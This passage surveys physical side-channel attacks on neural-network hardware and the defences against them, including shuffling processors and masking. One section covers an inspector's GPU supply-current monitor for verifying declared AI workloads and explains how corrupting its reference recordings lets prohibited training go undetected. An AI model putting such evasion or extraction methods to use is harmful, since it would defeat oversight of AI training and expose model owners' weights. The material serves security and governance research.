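The groups differed most near the end of inference, when the device chooses the category with the highest score. The traces partly reveal the network's confidence and whether its answer is right. GATEBLEED also exploited the network's confidence.

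Sanjaya and Mishra tested small networks on a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M4 and an 8-bit XMEGA microcontroller. The best score was 0.907, where guessing would score 0.5. An attacker who could see the network's full list of probabilities scored 0.945.

That best result came from a network that had largely memorised its training data. It classified 93.9% of its training images correctly but only 19.0% of new ones, so a correct answer was by itself strong evidence that an image had been in the training set. When the researchers used only images that the network classified correctly, the score fell to 0.685.

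They also trained networks on different numbers of MNIST digits. All of them classified at least 99.9% of their training images correctly. These are the results on the Cortex-M4:

| Training images | Accuracy on new images | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70.4% | 0.79 |
| 500 | 83.7% | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 89.7% | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 92.2% | 0.62 |
| 5,000 | 94.9% | 0.57 |

MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a network trained on all of them would probably leak very little. The attack is a greater danger to networks trained on small sets of private data, such as the records of a few hundred patients, although the researchers tested it only on images.

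### Recognising the type of program

Power readings can also show what kind of program a chip is running. In *HAWC-Leak*, Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguished three encryption and hashing circuits, a small neural network and an idle state on an FPGA. Their classifier made no mistakes, but only one accelerator ran at a time, even when the chip contained two. They warn that the classifier may have overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of their recordings. One possible cause is that they used different recording lengths and sampling rates for different programs, which an attacker could not do without knowing the program.

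### Checking declared work from supply current

An outside inspector could use the same leakage to check how a company uses its GPUs. If an international agreement banned certain training runs, the company might declare that a GPU only answers users' queries, and the inspector would need to confirm this. The GPU's own power readings are poor evidence because the company controls the software that reports them and could replay old readings during a hidden run, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Using the inspector's own external probe avoids this problem.

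*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested such a probe on an Nvidia H200. A coil around the GPU's supply cable measured the current about 200,000 times per second. The recordings total 23.4 hours and cover idle time as well as training and inference with a language model of 168 million weights.

The inspector records only the permitted work, which here was idling, reading prompts and generating tokens. A statistical model trained on these recordings scores how unusual each five-second window of new data is, and the inspector flags windows that score above a threshold. The inspector needs no examples of prohibited training, and so does not have to anticipate how a company might hide it.

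The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran the check continuously and had it raise an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. In this test, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the 8.8-hour test suggests, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The remaining half hour of token generation caused no alarms, but that is too little time to rule out several false alarms per hour. The continuous test also used only one of the five disguises and included no declared prompt reading.

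An alarm means only that the work was not on the declared list. The work may not have been training, since ordinary scientific calculations also kept the monitor in alarm almost all the time. A company that served many models would have to declare each type of work, and the inspector would need recordings of every type. Kimpson tested one GPU, whereas large training runs use thousands. The tests also did not include disguises adapted to the detector.

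### How a corrupt reference hides training

The inspector's recordings of permitted work form the reference for the check. The inspector has to make them on the company's own GPU, which gives the company a chance to corrupt them. The statistical model is trained on the first of the reference's two parts, and the threshold is the score that only 5% of the windows in the second part exceed.

Suppose the second part has 340 windows of permitted work, and the company secretly adds 18 windows of training, which is 90 seconds in a recording of about half an hour. These windows make up just over 5% of the total and have the highest scores, so the threshold rises to a level typical of training. In Kimpson's experiment, this made the monitor miss every window of the disguised run that most resembled permitted work.

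Training in the first part has a similar effect because the model learns to treat it as normal. When one common type of training made up 7% of this part, the monitor no longer flagged that type at all. In both cases, the inspector can't tell from the alarms that the check has failed, because the monitor raises no extra alarms on permitted work.

An honest mistake can cause either an obvious failure or a silent one. When Kimpson left idle time out of both parts, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, which an inspector would soon notice. When idle time was missing only from the first part, the idle time in the second part scored high and raised the threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms.

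An inspector can test the monitor by running known training. This would expose the mistake with idle time, because the monitor with that mistake flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows. It would miss the 18 added windows, because the monitor affected by them still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The test therefore has to use training that resembles permitted work as closely as a hidden run might.

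Kimpson also recommends that the inspector make sure the company cannot train during the reference recordings, and that the recordings be spread over several sessions. A reference from four minutes of a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

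## Processors that randomise instruction order

Correlation power analysis (CPA) compares readings taken at the same point in many traces. If a processor runs a multiplication at a different point in each trace, most of the readings at any one point come from other work. On the Cortex-A72, this variation was a side effect of a busy, complicated processor. Other designs create it deliberately by shuffling the order of operations.

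### How many more traces the attacker needs

Suppose a multiplication gives a correlation of 0.1 and an attacker needs 1,000 traces. If the processor instead runs the multiplication at any of eight positions, each equally often, only an eighth of the traces contain it at any given position. The covariance between prediction and reading falls to an eighth, while the overall spread of the readings stays about the same, so the correlation also falls to an eighth. The number of traces needed scales with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker needs 8² = 64 times as many, or 64,000.

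The attacker can do better by adding the readings at all eight positions. The sum always includes the multiplication, but also the noise from all eight readings. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of readings, so the correlation falls by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and the attacker needs eight times as many traces.

| Attack | Correlation | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 0.1 | 1,000 |
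| One of eight positions | 0.0125 | 64,000 |
| Sum of eight positions | 0.035 | 8,000 |

This assumes that the noise is similar and independent at each position, that the other operations are unrelated to the attacker's prediction, and that the attacker knows where the eight positions are. It also assumes that the multiplication is equally likely to run at each position. If it ran at one position half the time, an attacker who watched that position would need only four times as many traces.

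Clavier, Coron and Dabbous (2000), in *Differential Power Analysis in the Presence of Hardware Countermeasures*, derived both results for smart cards that insert dummy cycles at random. In their example, the target operation was spread over about 28 cycles. A direct attack would need 784 times as many traces as it would without the dummy cycles. Summing reduced the increase to 28 times, from 120 traces to 3,360. The summing method also worked against a real card.

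Some estimates for neural networks are far higher. In *BlackJack*, Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) calculated that shuffling the 64 weights of a single neuron would delay an attacker by about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years. Their figure is based on the 64! possible orders of the weights, but CPA does not require the attacker to find the order. The attack on the unprotected network took 100 traces, so by the arithmetic above, an attack on the shuffled one should take about 410,000, or 6,400 with summing. Ganesan and colleagues tested the shuffled network with at most 1,000 traces, too few to show which estimate is right.

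### ShuffleV

*ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) is a modified version of Ibex, a small open-source RISC-V core that issues one instruction at a time. It shuffles the instructions of any program without changes to the program's code. A buffer holds the next few instructions, four in the main version. The processor picks a random place in the buffer, runs the nearest instruction that is ready, and fetches another to replace it.

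An instruction is ready when it is not waiting for a result from an earlier one. Suppose the buffer holds four instructions that load a weight, load an input, multiply the two, and advance a pointer to the next weight. The multiplication must wait for both loads. The processor can advance the pointer at any time, even before the load that uses its old value, because it writes the new value to a spare register. The four instructions can therefore run in eight of the 24 possible orders. The version that the researchers attacked also kept loads and stores in their original order, which leaves four.

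Each addition to a running total needs the previous total, so ShuffleV changes when the additions happen but not their order. An attacker can still predict the totals, but not when they will appear.

The test program added up five products of known inputs and secret weights. Narkthong and colleagues recorded up to a million electromagnetic (EM) traces, and a signal from the program marked exactly when each computation began:

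| Processor | Slowdown | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ibex | – | 150–670 per weight |
| Ibex with random dummy instructions | 37.5% | 10,000–37,000 per weight |
| ShuffleV | 13.7% | 45,000–130,000 for four weights; fifth not recovered |
| ShuffleV with dummy instructions | 41.8% | No weights recovered |

Dummy instructions alone failed because they changed the length of the traces. The attacker could select traces of similar length, which were mostly aligned, and discard the rest. ShuffleV's running time varies much less, so selecting traces by length is less useful against it.

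The attack on ShuffleV narrowed each of the first four weights to five equally good candidates. Narkthong and colleagues count this as a 20% success rate, but it leaves at most 625 combinations for all four weights. Because the earliest instructions can move very little, the researchers attribute the leak to the start signal, which was more precise than a real attacker's would be.

The failure to recover the fifth weight is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers do not report summing readings across positions. In a test with a complete network, the multiply-accumulate (MAC) instructions moved by up to 13 cycles in one direction and 19 in the other, a range of 33 positions. If the fifth weight were spread evenly over 33 positions, an attack on one position would need about 730,000 traces instead of 670. Summing the readings from all 33 would reduce this to about 22,000.

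ShuffleV took 9–13% more cycles than Ibex on six image-recognition networks, including MobileNetV2 and ResNet50. The test chip needed 23% more look-up tables, the basic logic blocks of an FPGA, and used 14% more energy per inference on a small network.

Ordinary out-of-order processors do not give the same protection because nothing in them ensures that the instruction order is unpredictable. Narkthong and colleagues give a stronger reason, that these processors reorder instructions identically in every run, but the order can vary because a cache miss can change which instructions are ready.

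### PermuteV

Narkthong and Xu (2025), in *PermuteV*, reduced the overhead two months later by shuffling the passes through a loop instead of single instructions. A neuron with 16 inputs might use a loop that multiplies and adds 16 times. The order does not affect the total, at least with whole numbers. (Floating-point rounding can make a small difference.)

The processor picks a random starting point and works through the loop in small blocks, shuffling the passes within each block. For a loop of 16 passes, with blocks of four and a start at pass 3, it runs passes 3 to 6 in random order, then 7 to 10, then 11 to 14, and finally 15, 0, 1 and 2. Over many runs, each pass is about equally likely to fall at any of the 16 positions.

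A modified compiler identifies which loops are safe to shuffle. The number of passes must be fixed before the loop starts, and no pass may depend on another except through an operation, such as a sum, that can be done in any order. New instructions add the shuffled position to a memory address as part of their normal operation, so the loop does not become longer. Narkthong and Xu therefore describe the slowdown as negligible.

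They attacked a 16-weight sum with a million EM traces. In one version of the attack, the attacker already knew all the weights before the one under attack. In the more realistic version, the attacker had to recover them in order:

| Processor | Traces for first weight | Weights recovered if earlier ones are known | Weights recovered in order | Extra look-up tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex | 213 | 16 | 16 | – |
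| PermuteV, blocks of 4 | 50,000 | 10 | 1 | 4.1% |
| PermuteV, blocks of 8 | 5,238 | 4 | 1 | 6.4% |

The result for blocks of four is close to the predicted 213 × 16² = 54,528 traces for the first weight. Blocks of eight needed only about a tenth as many, which Narkthong and Xu do not explain. Their simple random number generator may not have spread the passes evenly. The last weight always leaks to an attacker who knows the others, because the final total is the same in any order.

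Unlike ShuffleV, PermuteV changes the running totals, because each total depends on which products came before it. This is why the realistic attack stopped after one weight. However, the core multiplies and adds in separate steps, so an attacker could try to predict each product without knowing any other weight. Narkthong and Xu do not report trying this.

Longer loops give more protection. The two block sizes did equally well with 48 or more passes, and the researchers note that most loops in neural networks have at least a few hundred. Some inner loops are much shorter, such as one over a row of a 3 × 3 filter, but PermuteV can shuffle up to three nested loops at once.

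### When the random order leaks

Shuffling protects a network only while the order stays secret. Ganesan and colleagues attacked a standard software method that swaps each item in a list with a randomly chosen one. To choose the item, the program divides a random number and keeps the remainder. On an Arm Cortex-M0+, which divides in software, the time and power this takes depend on the numbers. Using a classifier, an attacker could recover the random number from a single trace, put the multiplications back in order and attack them as usual. BlackJack avoids the division by shuffling in hardware, which adds 0.56% to the running time and 2.46% to the chip area.

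*Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) instead repaired the software by disguising the numbers before the division. On a Cortex-M4, CPA needed a few hundred traces to recover a weight from an unprotected network but failed with 50,000 from the protected one, which ran 4–10% more slowly. Shuffling seven multiplications should increase the number of traces needed by a factor of at most 49, so the attack might have been expected to work. Wrong guesses scored higher than the right one, which suggests that it was wrong to treat the other activity as unrelated noise when calculating that limit.

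A random starting point is particularly weak protection if it leaks. In *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks*, Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues studied AES on an 8-bit microcontroller and used traces from known runs to learn how the starting point affected power consumption. An implementation that changed only the starting point was then as easy to attack as one without shuffling. PermuteV also shuffles within blocks, but an attacker who learned its starting point would need to search only four or eight positions for each weight.

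*Double Strike* exposes a similar problem in a defence based on approximate arithmetic. The defence, MACPruning, always processes the pixels that matter most to the network's accuracy and randomly skips some of the others. The remaining MACs then run at different times, and the attacker does not know which products are in the total. Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, rebuilt the defence on a Cortex-M4, because its developers had not released their code, and defeated it in four steps:

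1. The attacker learns the shape of the trace for an important MAC, an unimportant MAC and a skipped one. They differ because the program takes a different path for each.
2. The attacker uses these shapes to label every MAC in each trace.
3. The attacker sets the skipped pixels to zero when predicting the running totals.
4. The attacker cuts out the important MACs, joins them together so that they line up across all the traces, and runs CPA.

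Sorting the traces let the attacker recover 24 of the 25 important weights under attack with fewer than 50,000 traces, compared with three without sorting. In both cases, Casalino and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier weights. They note that a processor with multiple issue can produce several shapes for the same code, which would make the labelling harder.

Even if all executed MACs looked alike, an attacker could soon tell which ones are important, because those run every time. If the program skips an unimportant MAC half the time, the chance that it runs in all of 20 successive traces is about one in a million.

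The attack also recovered all ten of the unimportant weights it targeted, although the attacker had cut their MACs out of the traces. A weight sometimes leaked during the next MAC as well as, or instead of, its own. When an important MAC followed an unimportant one, the important MAC's part of the trace contained information about both weights. Casalino and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the Cortex-M4 carries out its multiply-accumulate instruction, but did not confirm this. The effect resembles the leakage from pipeline buffers on other Arm processors. A defence therefore has to separate the leakage of neighbouring operations as well as the operations themselves.

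### Masking

Shuffling leaves the secret values unchanged and makes them harder to find. Masking splits the values into random shares to disguise them. If the circuit keeps the shares apart, more traces do not help an attacker who looks at one moment at a time. The attacker has to combine readings that depend on different shares. Combining two such readings is called a second-order attack.

Masking adds time and circuitry because it complicates even addition. A carry from one binary digit to the next depends on both numbers, so the circuit must compute it from the shares without ever combining them. *BoMaNet* (2020) describes the first fully masked inference circuit, which took 3.5% longer than an unmasked one but was 5.9 times as large. An earlier, partly masked design, *MaskedNet* (2019), took 7,248 cycles, compared with 3,192 unmasked.

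Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, improved on *BoMaNet* with a faster adder. This reduced the circuit's area multiplied by time from 5.4 to 4.7 times that of an unprotected circuit. They found no first-order leakage in millions of power traces. The network's weights were all +1 or −1, so a network with larger numbers would also need masked multipliers.

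Dubey and colleagues added shuffling to masking to make second-order attacks harder, and one such attack failed with three million traces. Their circuit randomises only the neuron at which each layer starts, a method that Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found weak when measurements contain little noise. Shuffling and masking still complement each other, because masking makes the attacker combine several noisy readings and shuffling amplifies the existing noise, though it does not create any.

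ShuffleV and PermuteV have much lower overhead and work on ordinary processors, but the evidence for their security comes only from the attacks that researchers have tried. Masking can be proven secure mathematically, although the proof assumes that the hardware never combines the shares by accident. Casalino and colleagues note that masking's overhead grows quadratically as it protects against attackers who combine more readings.

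### What remains visible in caches and memory

None of these defences alone hides which memory a network uses. ShuffleV moves an instruction by a few to a few dozen cycles, whereas the *Cache Telepathy* attacker checked the cache only once every 2,000 cycles. The library would still make the same calls, and the attacker could work out the layer sizes from them.

PermuteV reorders memory accesses more, but only within blocks of four or eight neighbouring words, so that the cache works efficiently. Much of the shuffling therefore happens inside a single cache line, where a cache attacker cannot see it. By the end of the loop, the program has read the same addresses as it would without shuffling, so someone who probes the wires to a memory chip could still count them and estimate the size of the layer.

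Masking disguises values but not memory addresses, so a language model's embedding lookups would still reveal its tokens even if the embedding table were masked. Dubey and colleagues avoided memory and timing leaks by using a network that fits entirely on the chip and always does the same operations in the same time. They did not treat the layer sizes as secret. Puškáč and colleagues did not try to hide them either, and the numbers of layers and neurons remained visible in their power traces.

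The developers of ShuffleV and PermuteV expect the processors to give some protection against cache and timing attacks but have not tested this. They designed both for small devices that run only the manufacturer's software, where an attacker cannot normally install a program to watch the cache. On a shared computer, the network would also need a defence such as cache partitioning or memory accesses that do not depend on secret data.
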